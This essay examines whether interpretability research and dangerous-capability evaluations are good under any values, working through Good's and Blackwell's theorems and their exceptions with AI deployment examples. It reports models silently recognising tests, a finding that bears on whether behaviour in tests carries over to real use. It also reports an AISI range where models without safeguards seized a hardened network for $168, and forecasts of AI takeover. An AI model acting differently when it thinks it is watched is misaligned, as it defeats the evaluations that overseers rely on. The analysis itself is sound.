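# Is understanding AI models good under any values? The value-of-information argument and its exceptions

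## What is the argument that understanding AI models is good whatever one values?

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that would enable serious harm, such as attacking computer networks. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers do both kinds of work, largely to inform choices such as whether to release a model, what safeguards to put around it, and how a hospital or a ministry should protect its own systems.

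People who agree on little else about AI often agree that understanding AI models is worthwhile, and some infer that the case for it does not depend on anyone's ethical views. Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, seems to support them. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers a rational person's expected utility (roughly, how well she can expect things to go by her own standards) when she is choosing alone. The proof holds whatever she values. So if interpretability and evaluations supply free information about AI, it seems that an egalitarian, a libertarian and someone who cares only about animals should all want more of them.

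### What the two activities are

The behaviour of a large language model, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT, depends on billions of numbers that an automatic training process adjusts. Nobody writes rules for how it picks a word. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's maker, Anthropic, compares training to growing a plant, because engineers set the conditions but cannot predict the exact structure that emerges and have trouble explaining it afterwards. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a model working on a text produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Anyone who runs the model can read these numbers, but it is hard to know what they represent.

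One approach looks for patterns of activity, called features, that correspond to particular concepts. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million of them in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, and that researchers can sometimes trace how one feature triggers another. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which helps to trigger "Austin". However, Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layman's guide to the field, reports that by 2024 and 2025 different teams were mapping the same model and getting different results, and that attempts to use the maps, for instance in lie detection, generally did no better than simpler methods.

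A newer technique gives its results in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the model under study, one to turn an activation into a passage of text and the other to rebuild the activation from that passage alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the passage has to carry information about it. Because the training doesn't reward truth as such and the passages can contain false claims, the team checked its findings with independent methods.

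The team used the technique on Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it. In some cases the passages indicated that the model was treating its situation as a test, although it had written nothing to that effect. According to Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, this signal appeared on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in under 1% of real use. A company that relies on good behaviour in tests has reason to want to know this, since the behaviour may not carry over to customers. The signal has since become more common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from November 2026. In 43% of audit transcripts, interpretability tools linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post complains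 that Anthropic has not said in which direction the recognition shifts the model's behaviour, or how far.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test a model from the outside, by setting it a harmful task in a safe setting and watching whether it succeeds. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December, describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave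 the models a better starting position than the testers intended.

Results like these directly inform decisions. OpenAI has committed to a set of risk thresholds. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish given only a general goal. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the AISI result by telling organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Help Net Security reports that it also told them to patch vulnerabilities within hours and to replace or take offline any internet-facing system they cannot scan, patch or monitor.

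### The argument in steps

Expected utility is the standard way of scoring an option whose outcome is uncertain. Utility is a number that records how good an outcome is by the lights of the person choosing. It need not measure money or her own happiness: someone who cares about strangers, or forests, or the keeping of religious law can give high numbers to outcomes in which those things fare well. To score an option, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability she gives it, and adds up the results. In symbols, suppose the world may be in any of several states *s*. She gives each state a probability *p(s)*, and the action *a* has utility *u(a, s)* if the state turns out to be *s*. Then

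EU(*a*) = Σ *p(s)* × *u(a, s)*,

where the sum runs over all the states. A rational chooser, in the decision theorist's sense, picks the action with the highest expected utility. If she learns something first, she revises her probabilities by the rules of probability and then picks.

Two hospital managers might disagree about whether to take an old booking system offline when it faces the internet and nobody can patch it. The first thinks there is a 10% chance that attackers will break into it this year if it stays up. She rates a break-in at −50, the nuisance of taking the system offline at −3, and a quiet year with the system running at 0. Keeping it running scores 0.1 × (−50) = −5, which is worse than −3, so she would take it offline. The second manager accepts the 10% and the −50 but cares much more about patients who cannot book. He rates going offline at −8, so he would keep the system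 running. Although they disagree about what matters, both would want a free and perfectly reliable test of whether an attack would succeed. She could spare everyone the nuisance if the system would hold, and he could switch it off if it would not.

The general argument extends this thought to AI:

1. Free information, received before a choice, never leaves a rational chooser worse off in expectation, by her own values.
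2. Interpretability research and dangerous-capability evaluations produce such information, and it bears on choices that people face about AI.
3. So people of every ethical view should want interpretability research and dangerous-capability evaluations.

In this argument, an activity is "good under any values" if, for every set of utilities a person might have, her expected utility is at least as high with the activity as without it. "At least as high" allows for a test that is worth nothing to anyone because it changes nobody's decision. But the claim is strong because it covers every set of utilities, including those of people whose aims almost everyone else abhors. A version limited to the values that people in debates about AI commonly hold would be easier to defend but weaker.

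The information must also be "free", meaning that getting it involves no loss or wrongdoing by the chooser's own standards. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to experiment on a system that might be conscious objects to how the information is obtained, not to the information itself.

The list also omits a step. The claim about free information concerns the person who makes the choice, and very few people get to choose whether a laboratory releases a model. The rest are observers, who are affected by the choice but do not make it, and who may hold different values from the decision-maker. In the hospital, each manager wants the test if the decision is their own, but may not want the other manager to have it when the other is deciding. To reach people of every ethical view, the argument needs a further premise, which Good's theorem does not supply, that information which is good for whoever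 decides is also good for the people who live with the decision.

### Who has said something close to it

The best-known endorsements reach a similar conclusion without using the theorem. In the 2023 post *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Paul Christiano, who co-invented the now standard method of training models on human feedback, defended publishing what evaluators learn. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, a team he had helped set up that tests models for dangerous capabilities. He argued that such information reduces risk on balance, even if it also draws investment into AI, and he called its importance "pretty robust across worldviews".

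He gives fairly thin support for that phrase, and says himself that the post is not a complete argument. He offers his own reasoning and a presumption among scientists that accurate information tends to reduce risk. He also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe and whose background views differ greatly from Christiano's. Christiano observes that in Yudkowsky's accounts of how things go wrong, people often badly underestimate what a model can do. But he concedes that Yudkowsky would probably oppose sharing the information anyway, so people who agree that a fact is important may still disagree about whether to spread it.

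Christiano has since grown more alarmed. In lectures from November 2026, presented with an introduction in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says there is a high risk that AI systems will seize control from humans within three years. He still proposes transparency as one of the remedies.

In November 2025, two groups with very different forecasts published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then transforms the world within a few years. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had predicted in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would spread gradually, as electricity did. The first group's median dates for AI that can do virtually everything a top human can do ranged from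 2030 to 2035, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least another 50 years. All five nevertheless supported investment in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's computations), wanted independent auditors to evaluate the most advanced systems regularly, and called transparency "broadly beneficial in a variety of worldviews".

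Amodei argues most forcefully for interpretability. He hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal a tendency to deceive or a weakness in a model's safeguards before anyone relied on it. He expects AI to become central to the economy and national security, and finds it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how such systems work. His company sells AI and, as he openly says, hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, so he has a stake in the argument. But he gives reasons that would appeal to people with quite different concerns. Interpretability could expose misaligned systems and help block misuse. It could also allow AI to be used for tasks such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires an explanation for each decision, and show biologists what a model has learned about proteins. In a footnote, he adds that it might one day help establish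 whether AI systems have experiences that matter morally. The systems' own reports could not settle this, he says, because training might teach them to pretend.

Governments tend to present evaluation as neutral between aims. When AISI published its first survey of AI capabilities in December 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology stressed in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the survey was meant to give decision-makers everywhere clear data on what the systems can do, not to recommend policies. This is close to the theorem's setup, in which the tester supplies the facts and each chooser brings her own values.

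### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

Expected utility depends on the probabilities of states of the world and the utilities of outcomes. People who disagree about facts, such as how soon powerful AI will arrive or how likely it is to escape control, give different probabilities to the same states, while people who disagree about values give different utilities to the same outcome.

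Most of the endorsements span disagreements about facts. Kokotajlo and Narayanan disagree widely about when AI will match the best humans and what will slow it down, but they don't visibly disagree about what would count as a good result. Both camps want to prevent a misaligned AI with the power to cause a catastrophe, want humans to keep control of critical systems, and think it generally good for AI to spread through the economy. They say that transparency helps in a variety of worldviews, even if AI never comes to improve itself, and whether it will is a question of fact. Christiano's "worldviews" are also mostly rival opinions about how an AI takeover might happen and what would make one less likely.

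Amodei's list of reasons goes further, because it appeals to a shareholder, a biologist and an advocate for the welfare of AI systems, who want different things. But he also wants democracies to stay ahead of autocracies in AI. He says that his proposals have "few meaningful downsides", but they include controls on chip exports to China, and the Chinese government would be unlikely to agree.

The difference matters because people who share goals but disagree about the facts have a special reason to welcome evidence. Each expects it to prove her right, and would want to know if it didn't. Kokotajlo, Narayanan and their co-authors end their joint statement by proposing to develop measurements that would show which of their two futures is coming. No measurement could settle a dispute about what is worth wanting, and people on opposite sides of such a dispute may draw opposite lessons from the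 same result. From reading about the AISI test, a hospital's security team learns that it should patch faster, while a criminal learns that $168 of computing may be enough to take over a well-defended network.

The endorsements are decent evidence that understanding AI models is worthwhile on many forecasts of how AI will develop, but weak evidence that it is worthwhile under all values. That broader claim has to rest on its premises. The premise about free information has a proof, but the proof assumes an ideal reasoner who doesn't have to consider how others will react, and real people may sometimes have grounds for not wanting to know. Whether interpretability and evaluations supply the right kind of information is an empirical question. Tests can mislead or be very expensive, and the research behind them can teach developers how to build more powerful models. The premise about observers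 is the most vulnerable, because it fails if rivals react badly to what the decision-maker knows, if findings reach people who mean harm, or if the decision-maker wants something that the observer has reason to fear.

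## Why can free information not hurt a rational person choosing alone?

Someone who sees a free test result before making a choice can ignore it and do what she would have done without it. If she is rational, she will change her choice only when the result makes another option look better. Good's theorem formalizes this argument.

Good set out the proof in a three-page note answering a puzzle that Torsell traces to the philosopher A. J. Ayer in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024). Suppose someone is thinking of betting on a racehorse called Eclipse. She could use the chance that Eclipse wins given only that the champion jockey is riding, or the chance given many other relevant facts as well. On one view of probability, each figure is correct for the evidence it uses. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the second figure. Good answered that she can expect to do better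 if she does. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already proved a version in the 1920s, in a note first printed long after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published one in 1931.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a person will choose one action from a fixed list and can first see the result of a test for free. According to Good's theorem, her expected utility if she looks first is at least as high as if she chooses at once. The difference is the value of the information to her, so this value is never negative. The proof takes four steps.

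1. Call the action she would pick without the test *b*. If she chooses at once, her expected utility is EU(*b*).
2. Now suppose she looks at the result but does *b* regardless. Looking has changed neither the world nor what *b* leads to, so she still scores EU(*b*). This score is an average over the possible results: EU(*b*) = Σ *p(r)* × EU(*b* | *r*). Here *p(r)* is the probability she gives to result *r*, and EU(*b* | *r*) is the expected utility of *b* by the probabilities she will hold once she has seen *r*.
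3. A rational chooser does not do *b* regardless. After result *r* she picks whichever action is best in the light of *r*. Since *b* is still on the list, the action she picks scores at least EU(*b* | *r*).
4. Step 3 holds for every possible result, so it also holds for the average over results. Her expected utility from looking first is therefore at least EU(*b*).

Choosing the best option in each case does at least as well on average as choosing one option for all cases. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to setting taxes. A government that wants the highest total net income could impose one tax regime on the whole United States, or it could give each state the regime that works best there. The second approach can't do worse, because the government could still give every state the same regime.

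The version of the proof in Pettigrew's *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (2024) also shows when free information has value. Its value is strictly positive if the chooser thinks there is some chance of a result that would make her original choice no longer the best one, and zero if every possible result would leave her choice unchanged.

### A decision about deployment

In a simplified version of the release decision, a laboratory can deploy a model or hold it back, and there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. Deploying a safe model is worth 10, deploying a dangerous one is worth −*L*, and holding back is worth 0. If the laboratory has to choose immediately, the expected value of deploying is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × *L* = 8 − 0.2*L*.

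A free test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. The test would flag 180 of the dangerous models and 80 of the safe ones. The other 740 would pass, and only 20 of those would be dangerous. A pass lowers the probability of danger from 20% to 2.7%, and a flag raises it to 69%. Deploying only on a pass scores 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × *L*, or 7.2 − 0.02*L*.

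Three decision-makers accept all of these probabilities and differ only in their values, specifically in how bad they think it would be to deploy a dangerous model.

| Cost of deploying a dangerous model (*L*) | Choosing at once | Choosing after the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Deploy: 6 | Deploy on a pass: 7 | 1 |
| 100 | Hold back: 0 | Deploy on a pass: 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | Hold back: 0 | Hold back: 0 | 0 |

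Without the test, the first decision-maker would have deployed, and the test lets her stop the models that are probably dangerous. The second would have held back, because deploying untested scores −12, and the test lets her release the models that are probably safe. The third holds back whatever the result. A pass greatly lowers her probability of danger, to 2.7%, but she would deploy only if it were below about 1%.

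With this test, the value is positive for any *L* between about 4.4 and 360. Below that range, the decision-maker would deploy the model even if the test flagged it, and above it, she would hold the model back even if it passed. The value peaks at 6.4 when *L* is 40, where she would be exactly undecided without a test. People who are torn therefore have the most to gain from a test, while those with a strong preference either way may gain nothing.

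The test is worth nothing at *L* = 1,000 partly because there are only two options. Ramsey showed that any relevant information is worth something to a person who can adjust her action by degrees and whose best setting shifts smoothly as her probabilities change. A decision-maker who could fine-tune the safeguards around a model might therefore benefit from a test that someone who could only release or withhold the model would ignore.

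She can still end up worse off for having looked, because true evidence can mislead. Pettigrew gives the example of someone deciding whether to go for a walk, who thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to her, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out has an expected utility of 7, so she does better to stay in. Then she learns, correctly, that it isn't raining. This raises the expected utility of going out to 10, so she goes, but the weather turns out to be windy and she gets 6 instead of 8. In the deployment example with *L* = 100, there is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous and passes the test. The decision-maker then loses 100, whereas without the test she would have held back and lost nothing. She accepts this risk because of the 72% chance that the model is safe and passes.

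### Comparing one test with another

Good compared having a test with having none. The mathematician David Blackwell had already asked when one test is better than another for everybody, and his answer is the strongest formal support for the phrase "any values". According to Blackwell's theorem, one test is at least as good as another for every chooser, whatever her values, beliefs and options, exactly when the second is a noisier copy of the first. The second test is a noisier copy if someone who saw only the first test's result, and knew nothing else about the model, could reproduce the second test's error rates by adding some randomness.

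Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved this for problems with two states of the world, such as the deployment example, and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein then proved it for tests with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction.

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove, and QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* sketches the argument. Someone with the better test can imitate the worse one by adding the noise to her result and following whatever policy she would have followed with the worse test, so she can always do at least as well. Good's theorem follows, because having no test is equivalent to having one so noisy that its result is unrelated to the model. The other direction, which is harder to prove, is that if the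 second test is not a noisier copy of the first, some possible chooser would do better with the second.

To see the effect of noise, suppose a clerk randomly reverses the test's result 20% of the time before reporting it, and the decision-maker knows this. The reports now flag 74% of dangerous models and 26% of safe ones.

For *L* = 100, deploying on a reported pass scores 0.592 × 10 − 0.052 × 100, so the value of the test falls from 5.2 to 0.72. For *L* = 10, it falls from 1 to 0, because a reported flag now means only a 42% chance of danger. Someone with *L* = 10 will deploy at any chance below 50%, so she deploys regardless of what the clerk reports. The noisy reports help only people whose *L* is between about 14 and 114, and all of them would have gained more from the original test.

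*Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World* (Börgers, 2023) shows that, when there are two states, varying *L* is enough to determine whether one test is at least as good as another for every chooser. The only decisions that need checking are simple ones, in which the chooser either gets 0 or takes an action that gains something in one state and loses something in the other. If one test is at least as good for every ratio of loss to gain, it is at least as good for every two-state decision, including one with a long menu of safeguards.

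Many pairs of tests fail this check. Suppose a second test flags every dangerous model but also 40% of safe ones. Deploying only models that pass scores 4.8 whatever *L* is, because no dangerous model passes. The decision-maker with *L* = 1,000, for whom the original test was worthless, gains 4.8 from this one. With *L* = 100, she gains slightly less than from the original test, 4.8 instead of 5.2. With *L* = 10, she gains nothing, because so many of the flagged models are safe that she would deploy them anyway.

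Under Blackwell's rule for tests with two outcomes, like these, one test is better than the other for everyone only if its results move the chooser's probabilities at least as far in both directions. The original test can move the probability of danger down to 2.7% or up to 69%, while the second can move it down to 0% or up to 38%, so neither is better for everyone. The clerk's reports, at 8% and 42%, fall inside the original test's range.

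This limits how far the two theorems support the argument about AI. People with any values can agree that either test is at least as good as no test, but they may disagree about which test is better. An institute with money for only one has to judge how large *L* is.

### What "any values" means here

Both theorems measure each chooser's gains by her own preferences. They assume nothing about what she wants, except that her preferences are consistent enough for utilities to represent them.

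Suppose a saboteur who wants to do harm controls the deployment decision. She rates deploying a dangerous model at +100, deploying a safe one at −10 because it does people good, and holding back at 0. Without the test she would deploy, for an expected utility of 20 − 8 = 12. With the test she deploys only the models it flags, for an expected utility of 18 − 0.8 = 17.2. The test is worth 5.2 to her, the same as it is worth to the decision-maker with *L* = 100, because both want to tell dangerous models from safe ones and both lose the same amount from each kind of mistake.

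By Good's theorem, whether the saboteur or the cautious decision-maker is choosing, the test is good by the chooser's own standards. The theorem doesn't add up gains across people or compare the saboteur's 5.2 with anyone else's losses, so it doesn't establish a single standard by which the test is good whoever uses it.

### What the proof assumes

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the conclusion that an informed decision is always at least as good as an uninformed one "clearly false". Ahmed and Salow accept that Good's reasoning is valid, so they think any counterexample must be a case where one of his premises fails. The main premises are these.

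- The information is free, which for Ahmed and Salow rules out costs in time and missed opportunities as well as money. In the deployment example, a decision-maker with *L* = 100 should accept any price for the test up to 5.2, while one with *L* = 10 should refuse to pay more than 1. If the test delays the release, the delay is part of the price.

- The chooser knows how reliable the information is. It need not be very reliable. A gambler with a free tip on a race loses nothing, in expectation, by listening to a poor tipster, provided she has an opinion about how often he is right. (If she knows he is always wrong, he is as useful as one who is always right.) But the proof uses her own probabilities throughout. Someone who overrates a test will still expect to gain from it, and may lose on average all the same.

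- She updates her probabilities correctly when she sees the result. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) contains a proof that, among rules that distort beliefs in a systematic way, only the correct one makes more information always better. Overreaction is enough to cause trouble. Take the decision-maker with *L* = 10 and the unreliable clerk. If she treats his flag as meaning that the model is more likely dangerous than not, when the true figure is 42%, she will hold back flagged models that she ought to deploy. Her expected utility is then 5.4, compared with 6 if she had never heard from him.

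- She knows in advance that she will update correctly and then pick the best option. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, imagines a prisoner who is sure that his captor is about to insert a worm into his brain, which will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. He has good reason to avoid the experiment. So does a compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then deliberately picks the worst option. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that mere uncertainty about one's future updating can be reason enough to refuse, and some rival theories of rational choice also allow a person to turn down free information.

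- Neither her options nor the rest of the world change because she has learned something. Skyrms takes his illustration from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When Abbott asks whether he is sure that it's dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check. An evaluation that altered the model it was testing would break this assumption. So would one whose result reached a competitor, if the competitor then changed his own plans.

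- She is the one who chooses. Step 3 of the proof relies on the same person seeing the result, picking the action and scoring the outcome, so the proof gives observers no assurance.

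## When can a person choosing alone have reason to refuse free information?

Some assumptions behind Good's theorem concern only the chooser, so they can fail even when she chooses alone. She may misuse what she learns, hold beliefs too vague to express as a single probability, be unsure what she has learned, or dislike risk more than expected utility theory allows. Philosophers have found that each of these failures can give her a reason to refuse free information. Some of their cases resemble problems a company could face when testing an AI model, while others require an infinite lottery or a near-perfect predictor.

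### Expecting to misuse the result

Good's proof requires a person to be certain that they will update correctly. Neth points out that hardly anyone can be, since people have strokes and make well-documented errors such as the gambler's fallacy (the belief that a fair coin is more likely to land tails after heads). Someone who can't rule out such an error may have reason to refuse evidence, even if they never make one.

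In one of Neth's examples, Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a coin whose bias she doesn't know. A small bet wins or loses $1, and a reckless one wins $2 or loses $10. Before the first toss, neither bet has an expected value above zero. If she sees the first toss, she ought to become two-thirds confident that the second will match it, which makes the small bet worth a third of a dollar. But she may overreact, become more than 90% confident and take the reckless bet. At the two-thirds confidence she considers correct before the toss, that bet is worth −$2. (Neth uses exactly 90%, where the two bets tie.) If ε is her chance of overreacting, seeing the toss is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε dollars, which is negative when ε is greater than one in seven.

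Neth proves that anyone who thinks there is any chance she will update wrongly should refuse free evidence before at least one possible choice. Neth also proves that such doubts never raise the value of evidence. Both results assume that her mistakes are unrelated to which option is best, which rules out mistakes that tend to lead her to the best option. Neth thinks this explains why teachers mark essays without names, since they might give too much weight to a student's earlier A, and why some investors avoid checking their portfolios daily for fear of reacting to noise.

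Organisations have similar reasons to doubt their own judgement. The managers who read a test result may have a launch date to meet, or they may panic. In the deployment example, each of the three decision-makers has reason to fear making a mistake.

| Cost of deploying a dangerous model (*L*) | Feared mistake | Value of the test if the mistake has probability ε | Refuse the test if ε is above |
|---|---|---|---|
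| 10 | Shelving a model that passed | 1 − 7ε | 14% |
| 100 | Deploying a model despite a flag | 5.2 − 17.2ε | 30% |
| 1,000 | Deploying a model because it passed | −12.8ε | 0% |

The test was already worthless to the last laboratory, so any chance that a pass will lead it to deploy is reason enough to refuse the test.

The middle row is less persuasive than it looks because it compares a laboratory that gives in to pressure after a test with one that holds back when there is no test. Managers who would explain away a flag would probably release an untested model too. If they would deploy with probability ε in either case, going without the test has an expected value of −12ε, and the test is worth 5.2 × (1 − ε), which is never negative. Refusing makes sense only if the testing itself causes the mistake, for instance because it gives managers an excuse for a release they would not otherwise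 have dared to make. That can happen, but a laboratory that gives this as its reason for not testing should have some evidence for it.

Real people also fall short of the ideal because they can't work everything out. Standard decision theory assumes that a person knows everything that follows logically from what she knows. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's worry that the theory would require someone betting on a remote digit of π to compute it, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Interpretability raises the same difficulty because a laboratory already has every number inside its model, and much of what researchers hope to discover follows from those numbers by arithmetic. An ideal reasoner would hardly need the research. It is valuable because people's reasoning is limited, but those limits may also lead them to misread the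 results.

### Beliefs too vague for a single number

Good's theorem assumes that the chooser gives each possibility a single probability. Many philosophers think a rational person with little evidence may instead hold a range, such as "between 10% and 90%". *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) shows that the theorem does not extend to such a person, because evidence can widen the range.

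In their example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss picks an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The chance of black is exactly 50%, because any shortage of black marbles in one urn is matched by an equal surplus in the other. A bet that wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white therefore has an expected value of 1.

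Suppose the chooser can find out, for free, which urn the coin picked. Since she has no idea what is in either urn, her probability of black widens from 50% to the range 0 to 100%, whichever urn it is. Philosophers call this dilation. The expected value of the bet now lies anywhere between −1 and 3. If she judges each option by its lowest expected value, a rule known as gamma-maximin, she will turn down the bet and get 0. Foreseeing this, she would pay up to 1 not to be told.

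Bradley and Steele picture such a person as a committee, with one member for each probability in her range. Mrs Black is sure that all the black marbles are in the first urn, and Mr White is sure that they are all in the second. Good's theorem implies that each would want to know which urn it was if they were betting alone. But both foresee that the committee will disagree once it knows the urn, and will decline the bet.

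A laboratory's experts can be an actual committee. Suppose they agree that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and *L* is 30, so deploying at once is worth 8 − 6 = 2. A free test will show whether the model can tell when it is being tested, and they think the two results are equally likely. Half of them believe that a model that can tell has a 35% chance of being dangerous, and one that can't has a 5% chance. The other half believe the reverse. Any expert deciding alone would deploy only after the result she found reassuring, so the test would raise her expected value from 2 to 4. But if the laboratory deploys only when no expert expects a loss, it will not deploy after either result, so the test lowers the expected value from 2 to 0.

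These cases depend largely on the choice of gamma-maximin, and Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule. It excludes an option only if every committee member is sure to do better, by her own probabilities, with some alternative. This rule always allows looking. After seeing the result, the committee might do what any given member would choose, so she can't be sure that looking will turn out worse than not looking. The rule may also allow refusing, but it never requires it. Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for people with vague beliefs does better than this.

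That saves a weak form of the theorem, in which gathering free evidence is always permitted. The weak form doesn't help a laboratory decide whether to run the test, since both running it and skipping it are permitted.

Wheeler goes further and concludes that Good's principle applies far more narrowly than many decision theorists believe, even for one person choosing alone. In Wheeler's example, someone thinks that Germany's chance of winning the next football World Cup is between 10% and 90%. She must either pay 50 cents or take a bet. The bet wins her €1 if Germany wins and a coin lands heads, or if neither happens, and otherwise loses her €1. Before she sees the coin, the bet has exactly a 50% chance of winning, so she prefers it. Once she sees how the coin landed, she thinks her chance of winning is between 10% and 90%. The bet's lowest expected value falls to −80 cents, so she pays the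 50 cents instead.

This example also relies on gamma-maximin, so Bradley and Steele's reply applies to it. Although the coin may seem a poor example of useful information, Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that someone with a set of probabilities can do better by ignoring even information that is relevant to what she wants to predict.

The split committee is the exception involving vague beliefs that matters most in practice, because organisations often give several people a veto and experts disagree about what findings mean. A laboratory in this position should try to agree on what each result would show before it runs the test.

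### Not knowing exactly what one has learned

Good treats an observation as the answer to a question whose possible answers don't overlap. In the first of two counterexamples by Ahmed and Salow, the answers do overlap. Someone can glance at a clock that has one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings. The glance tells her where the hand is only to within one position, so if it is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so her probability that the position is even rises to two-thirds. Likewise, if the position is even, she will come to think it is probably odd.

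Suppose she can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the position is even, or for a similar bet on odd. She buys neither if she doesn't look, but if she looks, she is certain to buy the losing one.

One objection is that she would learn "52, 53 or 54" only if the hand were at 53, so she could infer that it is at an odd number. Ahmed and Salow reply that she can't tell whether she has learned this or "51, 52 or 53". They admit that their account of perception is open to dispute, but they think a supposed platitude about looking before you leap shouldn't depend on settling that dispute.

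In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das reaches a similar conclusion without relying on blurred vision. Das starts from externalism about evidence, the view that a person's evidence can include facts about the world, such as that a wall is red, as well as facts about how things look to her.

Suppose someone is 99% confident that a wall is both red and made of sandalwood. She thinks there is a 0.5% chance that it is white under red light and a 0.5% chance that it is ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it, but it can't be both. At most one of her senses will be fooled, so she will learn from the other that the wall is red or that it is sandalwood, which rules out one of the two tricks. Whatever the wall is like, her confidence that it is red sandalwood will rise to at least about 99.5%, and she knows this before she looks.

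She can choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood and a guaranteed 0.9925. She now prefers the guaranteed amount, but after looking she will prefer the bet. By her present probabilities, she does better to choose before she looks.

Das considers several ways to avoid the problem and thinks each has a drawback. One is to count only how things seem as evidence, but Das fears that this leads to general scepticism about the outside world. Another is to change the rule for updating beliefs, but then the person would sometimes have to ignore evidence.

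The philosophical dispute is unlikely to determine whether anyone tests an AI model, because a test can print its result. A decision-maker who reads "pass" knows that she has read "pass", and the possible printouts don't overlap. But the test can still lead her astray if she writes down "the model is safe" instead of "the model passed". She will then treat the remaining 2.7% chance of danger in the deployment example as zero and deploy even when *L* is 1,000, at an expected loss of 12.8. Recording what the test showed takes little effort and guards against this mistake, although she still needs to know the test's error rates, which may be uncertain in practice.

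### Disliking risk

Ahmed and Salow's second counterexample uses a puzzle devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws a number from 1 to 100, and the chooser picks a ticket. In the first choice, ticket A pays $5 million on numbers 2 to 11, and ticket B pays $1 million on numbers 1 to 11. In the second choice, tickets C and D match A and B but also pay $1 million on numbers 12 to 100, so ticket D pays $1 million for certain.

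Most people prefer A to B but D to C. Nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, because the extra million is the same for both tickets. Yet some philosophers think it reasonable to put a special value on certainty.

Suppose a person with these preferences can find out for free whether the number is above 11. If it is, the two tickets on offer pay the same. If it isn't, C is now equivalent to A, and D to B, so she has to choose the same way in both choices. If she would then choose the $5 million, looking could lead her to take C in the second choice when she now prefers D, and nothing she might learn would make up for that. If she would choose the $1 million instead, the same problem arises in the first choice.

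The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which such caution is rational. A person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability, and good outcomes less. For instance, the person might square her probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. Suppose she faces the deployment example with *L* = 150. Before the test, relying on it means a 2% chance of losing 150, which she weights as about 4%, and a 72% chance of gaining 10, which she weights as about 52%. This scores −0.76, and holding back scores 0, so she would rather hold back. But once a model has passed, deploying it scores 1.47, so she will deploy it. She therefore has reason to refuse the test, whereas someone who maximised expected utility would gain 4.2 from it. The same cautious person would welcome the test if *L* were 100, and would hold back whatever the result if *L* were 200.

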